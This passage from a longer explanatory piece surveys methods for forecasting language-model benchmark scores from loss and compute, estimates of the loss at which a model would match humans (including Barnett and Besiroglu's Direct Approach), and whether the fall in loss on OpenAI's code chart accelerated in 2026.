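If the developer forecasts a loss of 2.20 and the finished model reaches 2.25, the error is about 2 percent, which would be respectable for a scaling law. But the forecast score would be 62.5 percent and the actual score 45 percent. At a loss of 2.50, the same error would change the score by only about a tenth of a point. The steepest part of the curve has a slope of a × k / 4, here 375 points per nat, so every 0.01 nats of error there changes the score by almost 4 points.

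The curve can also be wrong. If the small models all have losses above 2.4, their scores lie between 25 and 26.3 percent, and many curves fit them. A curve that levels off at 60 percent, with L₀ at 2.238, matches the one that levels off at 100 percent to within 0.05 percentage points at losses of 2.4 and above. At a loss of 2.0, however, it gives a score of 60 percent instead of 99.

### GPT-4's coding score

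OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two early forecasts. In one, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on held-out code from its own codebase, the same kind of text as in its 2026 chart. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The other forecast went directly from compute to capability. It concerned HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

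average of -ln(pass rate) = α × C^-k

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows a very close match for the third-easiest group. According to OpenAI, the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

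This was impressive for 2023, but it didn't forecast GPT-4's HumanEval score, because an average of logarithms doesn't determine the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, its ordinary score is 50 percent, while the average logarithm corresponds to 30 percent. The formula also requires every small model to solve every problem at least once in many attempts. That requirement probably explains why 15 problems are missing, and a new capability would have shown on those problems.

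OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, the larger of its earlier models did worse than the smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Averages and single tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, connected general loss to benchmark scores. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted

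error rate = ε - k × e^(-γL)

where L is the loss on web text and the other letters are fitted constants. This curve has the flat start and the steep climb of a sigmoid, but doesn't level off at the top.

One study forecast the average error rate over 17 tests for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using models that together took a twentieth of its compute to train. The forecast missed by 0.05 percent of the true value. Forecasts for models trained on two other collections of web text missed by 0.14 and 2.9 percent.

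Forecasts for individual tests were much less accurate than those for the average. Across four tests and three training datasets, they missed the true error rate by 2 to 82 percent of its value. The largest misses were on HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations. If a model's true error rate is 30 percent, a miss of 80 percent puts the forecast off by 24 percentage points. Averaging probably helped because misses in opposite directions cancelled out.

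Even the forecast of the average depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which used the most training compute of the small models, the error rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. They had also chosen the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance.

When Meta developed Llama 3 in 2024, it forecast the model's score on a single test, ARC-Challenge, which is a set of hard school science questions. As Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Meta first predicted the log loss on the right answers and then converted that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid. Loss on a test's own answers reflects the tested skill more directly than loss on general text.

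Bhagia and colleagues applied the same two steps to eight tests. They built a "ladder" of 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths of time. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two larger models. For the first step, the researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with separate constants for each test.

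The fitted curve for HellaSwag shows unequal gains from equal falls in loss. As loss on the right answers falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 bits per byte, accuracy rises from about 30 percent to 38, 56, 78 and 91 percent. At its steepest, the HellaSwag curve rises 2.3 percentage points for each 0.01-bit fall in loss, compared with 0.9 for MMLU and 0.5 for CommonsenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge.

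The next table gives the forecasting errors for the 13-billion-parameter model, in percentage points. The last column comes from a version of the forecast that used loss on C4's web text for the middle step.

| Test | Error, using loss on the right answers | Error, using loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| HellaSwag | 2.1 | 4.7 |
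| CommonsenseQA | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.5 |

General loss did slightly better on average, but only because of the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer loss on the right answers because they give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag. Those tests have over 10,000 questions each, so chance affects their scores less. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, which limits how well anyone could forecast it.

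Predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, worked better than predicting accuracy directly. When Bhagia and colleagues fitted accuracy to model size and data in a single step, the average error was over 30 points. They also found that accuracy forecasts tended to be worse on tests where the loss of the largest of their small models varied more across its last ten saved copies (a correlation of 0.82 over ten tests). A developer can check this variation before training the large model.

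### Probability on the wrong options

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is calculated in several steps, starting from a log probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined these steps to see where the connection with compute weakens. For five families of open models and twelve tests, they measured how closely the models' scores on each question tracked training compute.

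On about 90 percent of ARC-Challenge questions, compute had a correlation above 0.75 with the log probability of the right option among everything the model could have written. Turning log probabilities into probabilities made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. Dividing the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the proportion of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40 percent. The Brier score, calculated from the resulting shares, correlated with compute about as poorly, and accuracy correlated even less.

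So benchmark scores become harder to forecast mainly when the wrong options enter the calculation. A made-up question with two options shows how this can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the right option (nats) | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Probability of the right option | 1% | 2% |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.8% | 3% |
| Right option's share of the two | 56% | 40% |
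| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the smaller one does, but still gets the question wrong. It has become better at recognising plausible answers, both right and wrong, and the wrong option gained more probability. An accurate forecast of the log loss on right answers would therefore not have predicted this result. Switching to a continuous score such as the Brier score would not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer's earlier paper on emergence as a mirage proposed continuous scores as a remedy for sudden jumps.

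Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. This explains well why single questions are hard to forecast, but it is less convincing for whole tests. Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU to within a point without using the wrong options, so a test's total score can be much easier to forecast than its individual questions.

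As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Like Wei and colleagues, they found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such forecasts could work.

Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler approach along these lines. They replaced the loss on the right answer with the log loss on its share of the probability given to the listed options. This predicted accuracy a little better when they used the loss's true value, but accuracy was too sensitive to this loss to forecast well. PIQA has two options, so a model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At 0.65 nats, accuracy was already 83 percent, because a model needs only slightly more than half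 of the probability on the right option to choose it. A model that gave the right option 52 percent on every question would have a loss of 0.65 nats and a perfect score. Small errors in the forecast loss therefore became large errors in the forecast accuracy, and the average error over the eight tests rose to about 5 points.

### How many tests follow a curve?

Gadre and colleagues averaged 17 of the 46 tests for which they had results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted all 46 by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tests, or 39 percent, improved smoothly, as Gadre and colleagues' formula describes. On the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

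The 39 percent figure somewhat understates how well the two-step method can work. Lourie and colleagues count a test as irregular if a sigmoid fits it better than the simpler formula does, because sigmoids are hard to extrapolate. But a forecaster who already has some models past the bend in the curve could still use a sigmoid. The models were also small, and some of the tests may have been too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that better techniques might overcome the difficulties.

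Their other finding is harder to dismiss. At least three of ten tests showed different trends in Gadre and colleagues' study than in a second group's, though both groups had trained models on some of the same text. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered more answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's study, apparently because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

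The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, the test of conversational questions, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on web text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on program code instead, the C4 models did better at the same loss. The relationship between loss and score again depends on the training data, so a curve fitted to one developer's models may be useless for another's.

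In their 2026 paper on small experiments, Lourie and colleagues add that forecasting scores involves the same tuning problems as forecasting loss, and that these problems compound over several stages of training and many tests. They conclude that well-chosen scores can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

### Looking at single tokens

Some researchers now use finer measurements than the average loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model read worked solutions that human experts or stronger models wrote for a test's questions, and record its predictions at each token. One measure is how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely choices, with common tokens counting for more. They combine ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting tokens, which gives 80 measures.

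They tried these measures on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with many saved copies from its training. They used copies from the first 80,000 steps to forecast scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training compute. For each test, they chose the measure that extrapolated best within the early period. The average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on general loss and 5.5 for a sigmoid based on compute.

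The new measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests, loss on three and compute on two. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with the new measures and 9.4 with loss, while on ARC-Easy it was 4.9 with the new measures and 0.1 with loss. All ten forecasts come from one training run of one model. Before a large run, a developer most needs forecasts between models of different sizes, but Patel and colleagues don't know whether the same regularity holds there. On harder tests, such as competition mathematics, they extrapolated only the measures, not the scores.

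In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores instead of using a formula. Its training data came from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's scores from the first fifth of its training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

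The network's average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to average loss. The sigmoids had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80 percent ranges contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow.

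Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that averaging the loss throws away useful information. Their own comparisons suggest that most of the improvement over the sigmoids came from the trend in the early scores. On the ten best-known tests, the sigmoids' forecasts were off by 3.6 points on average. A version of the network given only the early scores, and no losses, was off by 2.1. Adding the token probabilities reduced the error to 1.8, while adding the average probability instead raised it to 2.8.

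The sigmoids' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar models as on new runs of familiar ones. The unfamiliar models were the Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with a running internal state. The network's errors were lower than the sigmoids' on these models too, but it can't make a forecast until a fifth of the new model's training is done. By then the developer has chosen the model's size and data and has used a fifth of the compute.

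### Straight from compute to score

OpenAI's coding forecast left out the loss altogether, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far that approach reaches. They used the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. The models wrote out full answers, so probability on wrong options was not an issue. A model passed a problem if at least one of its k attempts was right. The formula was OpenAI's with a floor added:

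-ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

All three constants change with k. The researchers fitted them to GSM8K results from models trained with less compute, then forecast the results of the model trained with the most compute, which had 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

With one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecast became reliable once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with at least about a thirtieth. Even then, the forecasts for one and 100 attempts were off by about 10 percent in the logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that passes 2 percent of problems, the forecast would be between 1.4 and 3 percent.

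The fitted constants also need careful interpretation. For a single attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would lift the pass rate above e^-2, or about 14 percent. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K in 2023, although OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training and had it write out its reasoning. The 14 percent might be a limit for models trained like Pythia, but it is not a limit for language models in general. With 100 or more attempts, the floor set by E₀ disappeared and the rest of the curve got steeper.

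When Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution, the fitted constants were much steadier. They hardly changed even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, whereas the constants of the compute formula settled only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target. But the forecasts were only about as accurate as before.

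### Tests that small models still fail

OpenAI's formula and the direct fits to compute need pass rates above zero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Fitting a sigmoid requires some models that score above chance, because otherwise the data don't determine where the curve bends. The methods of Patel and Hu and their colleagues use early scores from the model being forecast. All of these methods therefore work best once a task is above chance, but the forecast that would matter most for safety is of a capability that no existing model shows.

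Bhagia and colleagues tested their models with two question formats. In their main experiments, they inserted each answer separately after the question and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists the options and the model must reply with a letter. The small models only guessed in this format, as did the two large models early in their training. The large models' scores then rose sharply on all the tests at once, around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the larger one. The shared timing suggests that they had learned to answer with letters, rather than learning eight subjects at the same moment.

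No sigmoid fitted this whole curve. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points, but only by using results from after the jump, by which time the smaller model was about halfway through training and the larger one about a quarter of the way through.

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on the task being forecast. Snell and colleagues (2024) did this with saved copies of a model, so that its scores would carry some signal before it could do the task from a prompt alone. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with several other ways of using a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the performance of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning and using the small model's ordinary scores were among the least successful methods. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems,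 the small model's accuracy drifted down with more training while the large models improved.

Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, measures the small model's log loss on a solution written by a much stronger model. It weights each token by the stronger model's confidence in it, so arbitrary choices such as numbering and line breaks count less than the steps of the argument. The weighted loss falls steadily even while the small model's accuracy is still noise.

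They trained the small and large models on the same text, in amounts from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and fitted a curve from the small model's weighted loss to the large model's score. On six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and coding, the average error on results left out of the fit was between 1.3 and 1.5 points. That is among the lowest errors in this literature, even though the small model's own scores on these tests give almost no information about the large model's.

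But Koh and colleagues could fit the curve only because they already had scores from the large models. The loss on a reference solution is meaningful even for a model that can't do the task, but converting that loss into a score requires scores from some models that can. In a further experiment, they fitted a curve between models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on one training dataset and applied it to another without refitting. This would let a developer compare datasets for a 7-billion-parameter model by training only the smaller models, with a seventh of the compute, but it wouldn't show what the first model of a new size could do.

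## What level of loss would match a human?

If researchers knew what log loss matches a human, they could extend the curve of loss against compute to that level and estimate how much compute a human-level model needs and roughly when someone will train it. In 2021 the forecaster Matthew Barnett drew a trend line through the perplexities of successive language models and noted where it crossed estimates of human perplexity. He later described the attempt, and why he abandoned it, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023).

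Reliable estimates of human perplexity were hard to find. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that one estimate, 12 per word, had not been measured directly. It came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extended it far beyond the best of them. A 2020 presentation compared the resulting estimate with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, a model would need about 50 times GPT-3's compute to close that gap.

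### A guessing game

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people on next-token prediction, the task that language models are trained on. Sixty participants worked through passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing the right one. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

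Some of the gap came from tokenization, since people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this also excluded many rare names, which models know better than people do, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the shrinkage was due to tokenization.

Log loss is harder to measure in people, because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second game, 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates for the next token. One was the real token and the other came from the smallest version of GPT-2. They rated how likely the first candidate was compared with the second, choosing from 11 values between 1 and 99 percent. Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability:

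probability of the right token = 1 / (sum of every token's likelihood relative to the right one)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, and a reader thinks one wrong token is half as likely as the right one and the other is a quarter as likely. The reader's probability for the right token is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 percent, which is a loss of 0.56 nats. For a real vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum in the denominator from a small sample of likely tokens.

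People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the one for accuracy because it rests on 120 passages and assumes that all players share the same probabilities. Overconfident guesses also raise log loss sharply, so people may have done worse partly because they struggle to put numbers on their beliefs. The small samples, however, tend to make the estimated loss too low. Shlegeris and colleagues claim only that human perplexity is high, and they allow that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice.

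Older evidence doesn't give a precise level either. Around 1950 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English using two people as subjects. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier version of the 2022 study, converts his result to a perplexity of between 7 and 60 per token, or 1.9 to 4.1 nats.

### Why better guessers were not better workers

If matching human log loss meant matching human ability, models would have reached human ability around 2019 with GPT-2, which was still poor at answering factual questions. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and predicting are different tasks. A person answering an email can write either "Thanks for your help" or "Many thanks for helping", but a predictor has to give the right probability to both, and to every other opening the writer might have chosen. Much of a predictor's skill therefore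 goes into matching habits of phrasing that make no difference to a reader.

A memory for names and facts that no person could match also helps a model predict text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives this as a possible explanation for the models' lead, and adds that a model could beat people at predicting text and still be poor at planning.

The gap has since become a problem for psychologists who use language models to study reading. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become less useful for explaining how people read. They argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than readers can.

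### Human scores on benchmarks

Another approach is to estimate the loss at which a model would reach human scores on benchmarks. Finnveden (2020) did this in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, using the eight GPT-3 models. He sorted their benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1, and plotted them against the logarithm of the loss. He then used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to work out how much compute lower losses would take.

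Finnveden plotted performance against loss rather than model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. That was more text than the smaller models could use efficiently, so they were unusually good for their size. A trend based on size would have understated the gains from further scaling.

Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 roughly fit the smaller models' trend. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters and ANLI (a test of whether one statement follows from another), where scores stayed flat before rising. Finnveden extended the curves with both straight lines and sigmoids. He expected the lines to overestimate scores above 90 percent and the sigmoids, if anything, to underestimate them.

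He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times as much would be enough, and would have been "somewhat surprised" if 100 times as much were enough. Cheaper hardware and better methods might bring the cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade.

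Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his charts in April 2022, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in May 2023. GPT-4 is a fair test of his doubt about a hundredfold increase. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used, but Epoch AI put the largest training run of the time at around 10^25 operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3 used. The published scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 compare as follows.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
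|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79% | 95% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 78% | 88% |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 37% | 81% |

GPT-4 reached about the human level on HellaSwag but had clear room to improve on the other two, so Finnveden's caution was reasonable. The comparison reflects more than scale, since OpenAI had also improved its methods. Finnveden had expected such improvements, and thought that new designs or training methods might make compute 10 or 100 times as effective within five years.

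Finnveden also thought that a model with near-perfect results could easily learn customer service, scheduling and routine research help, but would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. GPT-4 bears this out, since it scored well on HellaSwag but nobody took it for a human-level worker. He added that "some simple variation" on such a model might be very capable. OpenAI later built reasoning models on base models with a loss close to GPT-4's, and they fit that description well.

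### How long could a model pass for human?

Barnett abandoned his 2021 threshold after considering the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. He had equated human-level loss with the entropy of text, which is the formula's irreducible loss, and no finite amount of compute gets a model's loss that low. A human-level model's loss would have to be above it by some amount. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to calculate that amount, the Direct Approach, based on how much text a judge must read to tell a model from a person.

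Suppose the judge knows the true probabilities of human text as well as the model's. Take the earlier example, in which "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely but the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the next word is "coffee", the odds shift by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 to 1, in favour of a human writer. If it is "tea", they shift by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1, in favour of the model. When the writer really is human, the logarithm of the odds moves towards "human" by an average of

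0.5 × ln 2.5 - 0.5 × ln 1.6 = 0.22 nats

This is the model's reducible loss on that word. The same is true of any text, because the divergence that makes up the reducible loss is by definition the average evidence per token, in human text, that the model didn't write it. For a judge who starts with even odds,

tokens needed = ln(odds wanted) / reducible loss

For odds of 100 to 1, the numerator is 4.6. The table shows how much text the judge needs after each successive fall of 0.1 nats.

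| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens needed for odds of 100 to 1 | Tokens added by the last fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | |
| 0.4 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 23 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Within the last fall, the judge needs 92 tokens when the loss is 0.05 nats above its floor, 460 at 0.01 and 4,600 at 0.001. So each equal fall adds more to the length of convincing text than the one before, and that length grows without limit as the loss nears its floor. This follows from the arithmetic of the floor alone, without any threshold or new skill. But doubling the length requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 49 times as much compute under the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

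Barnett and Besiroglu add two refinements. First, a judge who stops at a fixed level of confidence is sometimes wrong, which lowers the average evidence needed. At 90 percent confidence, the average is 1.76 nats instead of ln 9, or 2.20. Second, because each token depends on the text before it, they assume that the statistics of language stay stable over a long text, so that the evidence per token approaches its average.

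### From convincing text to competence

Inferring ability from imitation assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from other grandmasters only after 250 moves. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because weaker play would include mistakes that distinguished it sooner.

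They apply the same reasoning to science. If an expert couldn't tell a model's research papers from real ones even after reading a full paper, the model could presumably do research. They treat this as a possible route to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Human judges notice much less than an ideal judge would, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence per token by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a factor of 10 needs ten times as much text as an ideal one. Nobody had measured this factor, so Epoch AI polled its staff. The median guess was 53, the 15th percentile was about 10, and the 85th was 290.

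These figures allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts a typical paper at 5,600 tokens. If an expert with a slowdown of 53 needs that much text to be 90 percent sure, an ideal judge needs 106 tokens, and the model's reducible loss is 1.76 / 106, or about 0.017 nats. With the original constants, reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10^31 operations, more than a million times Epoch AI's figure for the largest training run of 2023. Barnett's central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 operations with 2022 algorithms, and he thought 10^40 was a reasonable hard upper bound.

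### An uncertain floor

In this calculation, a model matches a human at 0.017 nats above the irreducible loss, but even the corrected fit has a standard error of 0.03 nats on the irreducible loss, which is too large to determine the human level. At a loss of 1.85 nats, the corrected formula implies that an ideal judge needs 140 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. The judge would need 73 tokens if the irreducible loss were one standard error lower, and about 1,600 if it were one standard error higher.

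Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, made a similar point before the correction, calling the floor a "dangling parameter" that researchers can estimate only by fitting all the others. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the original study had badly overstated its precision. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

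With the corrected constants, the Direct Approach implies that the model in the example above needs about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reran Epoch AI's program with the new constants and got earlier dates for transformative AI.

The floor also differs from one kind of text to another. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to a general mixture, mostly from the web, and Barnett accepted that scientific papers might follow a different law. For the same reason, no one can place a human on OpenAI's chart without knowing the irreducible loss of the code used for it. If that were 0.70 nats per token, an ideal judge would need about 144 tokens to tell the code of the unreleased model, which has a loss of 0.732, from human code. The judge would need only 35 if the irreducible loss were 0.60.

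### Imitation and real work

A model doesn't have to imitate people to do their work. Programs play Go far better than any human, and an expert can easily tell their moves from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu agree, so they present their result as an upper bound. A developer who can train a model to imitate scientists perfectly should be able to automate their work, but there may be ways to do it that take much less compute. Barnett acknowledged that the true requirement could be so far below the bound that the method would be "fairly useless".

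It is more doubtful that imitation is sufficient. A model that writes a convincing report of experiments may never have run any. Barnett answered that if the papers are good and not fraudulent, the process behind them must include the essential steps of research. This is true, but a judge who sees only the text can't check that condition. Another critic objected that important papers go beyond earlier work, so the method might measure only how well a model can rehash known results. Barnett replied that he basically agreed with the criticisms but didn't find them devastating, because he was trying to improve on existing forecasts, which had similar flaws.

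The reducible loss measures evidence in human text, but a judge of a model's work reads the model's text, and the amount of evidence in the two can differ greatly. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at every token, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something no person would write. This adds only 0.001 nats to its loss on human text, so the formula implies that an ideal judge needs 4,600 tokens to detect it. But the first blunder is enough to identify the model, and on average it comes after 1,000 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu's full derivation includes both kinds of evidence, but the scaling law gives a number only for the evidence in human text. Sempere had a related worry about models whose output is nearly perfect apart from rare obvious flaws, such as the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures.

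### Slow judges

Sempere also disliked the slowdown factor. Judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, so he thought it more likely that people misread some of the evidence and count it for the wrong side. This may not matter much if the mistakes are random. A judge who counted 30 percent of the evidence for the wrong side would still have a net 40 percent pointing the right way, which is the same on average as a slowdown of 2.5. Consistent mistakes would be worse, because a judge who always took fluent prose as a sign of a human author might never identify the model.

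Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the factor with an experiment. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure who wrote it, and the researchers would compare their speed with an ideal judge's. They also proposed testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, by comparing its upper bounds with the compute that programs had needed to master each game.

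### Later revisions

Epoch AI turned the method into a forecast by adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. In July 2023 it changed the model because the compute estimate was an upper bound. The change moved every estimate closer to 10^25 operations. A requirement of 10^32, for example, became 10^30. By March 2024 the model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of 2029.

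The forecast relied on guesses for the slowdown factor and the length of text. When Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values, some of them moved the median a few decades later. Epoch AI warned against reading the forecast as its authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for a lower figure, a 47 percent chance before 2043. Barnett wrote from the start that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would be a better foundation than the alternatives. By April 2025, according to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Besiroglu's timelines ran to 2045 or later, at least 16 years after the model's median.

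## Does loss still track capability once models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Forecasts that use loss to predict human-level AI assume that lower loss will continue to mean greater capability. Most of the evidence for this comes from base models. Since late 2024, developers have also trained their models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This happens after pretraining, so it can't change the base model's loss. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets it apply the knowledge.

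OpenAI's chart covers the years before and after this change, so it can show whether loss and capability still move together.

### Seven times faster since February 2026

Cotra and Denain, of METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the chart's 13 released base models. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's unreleased model; including it would have made the second line steeper. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times for this speedup, depending on how one fits the trend.

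The slope of the first line depends heavily on one model, GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.073 nats in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.025 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Without GPT-3.5, a line through the other models released before 2026 falls by about 0.010 nats a year, which would make the later pace about 16 times as fast. The second line covers only nine months. Loss clearly began to fall much faster, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

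Scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown instead. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, if compute quadrupled every year and nothing else changed, each year's fall in loss would be 22 percent smaller than the last. Something other than steady growth in compute must have caused the acceleration.

### Four possible causes

One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should be the null hypothesis and that METR was wrong to leave it out. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the improvements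 it had accumulated and use computing capacity it hadn't been able to exploit. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, so the five or six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for at least one larger run.

The chart fits this account well. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.041 nats a year, more slowly than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The steep fall in 2026 therefore looks more like catching up with the earlier trend than getting ahead of it. OpenAI's choice of which models to release may also explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had reached 0.876 nats by February 2025, but OpenAI's next three base models all had higher losses.

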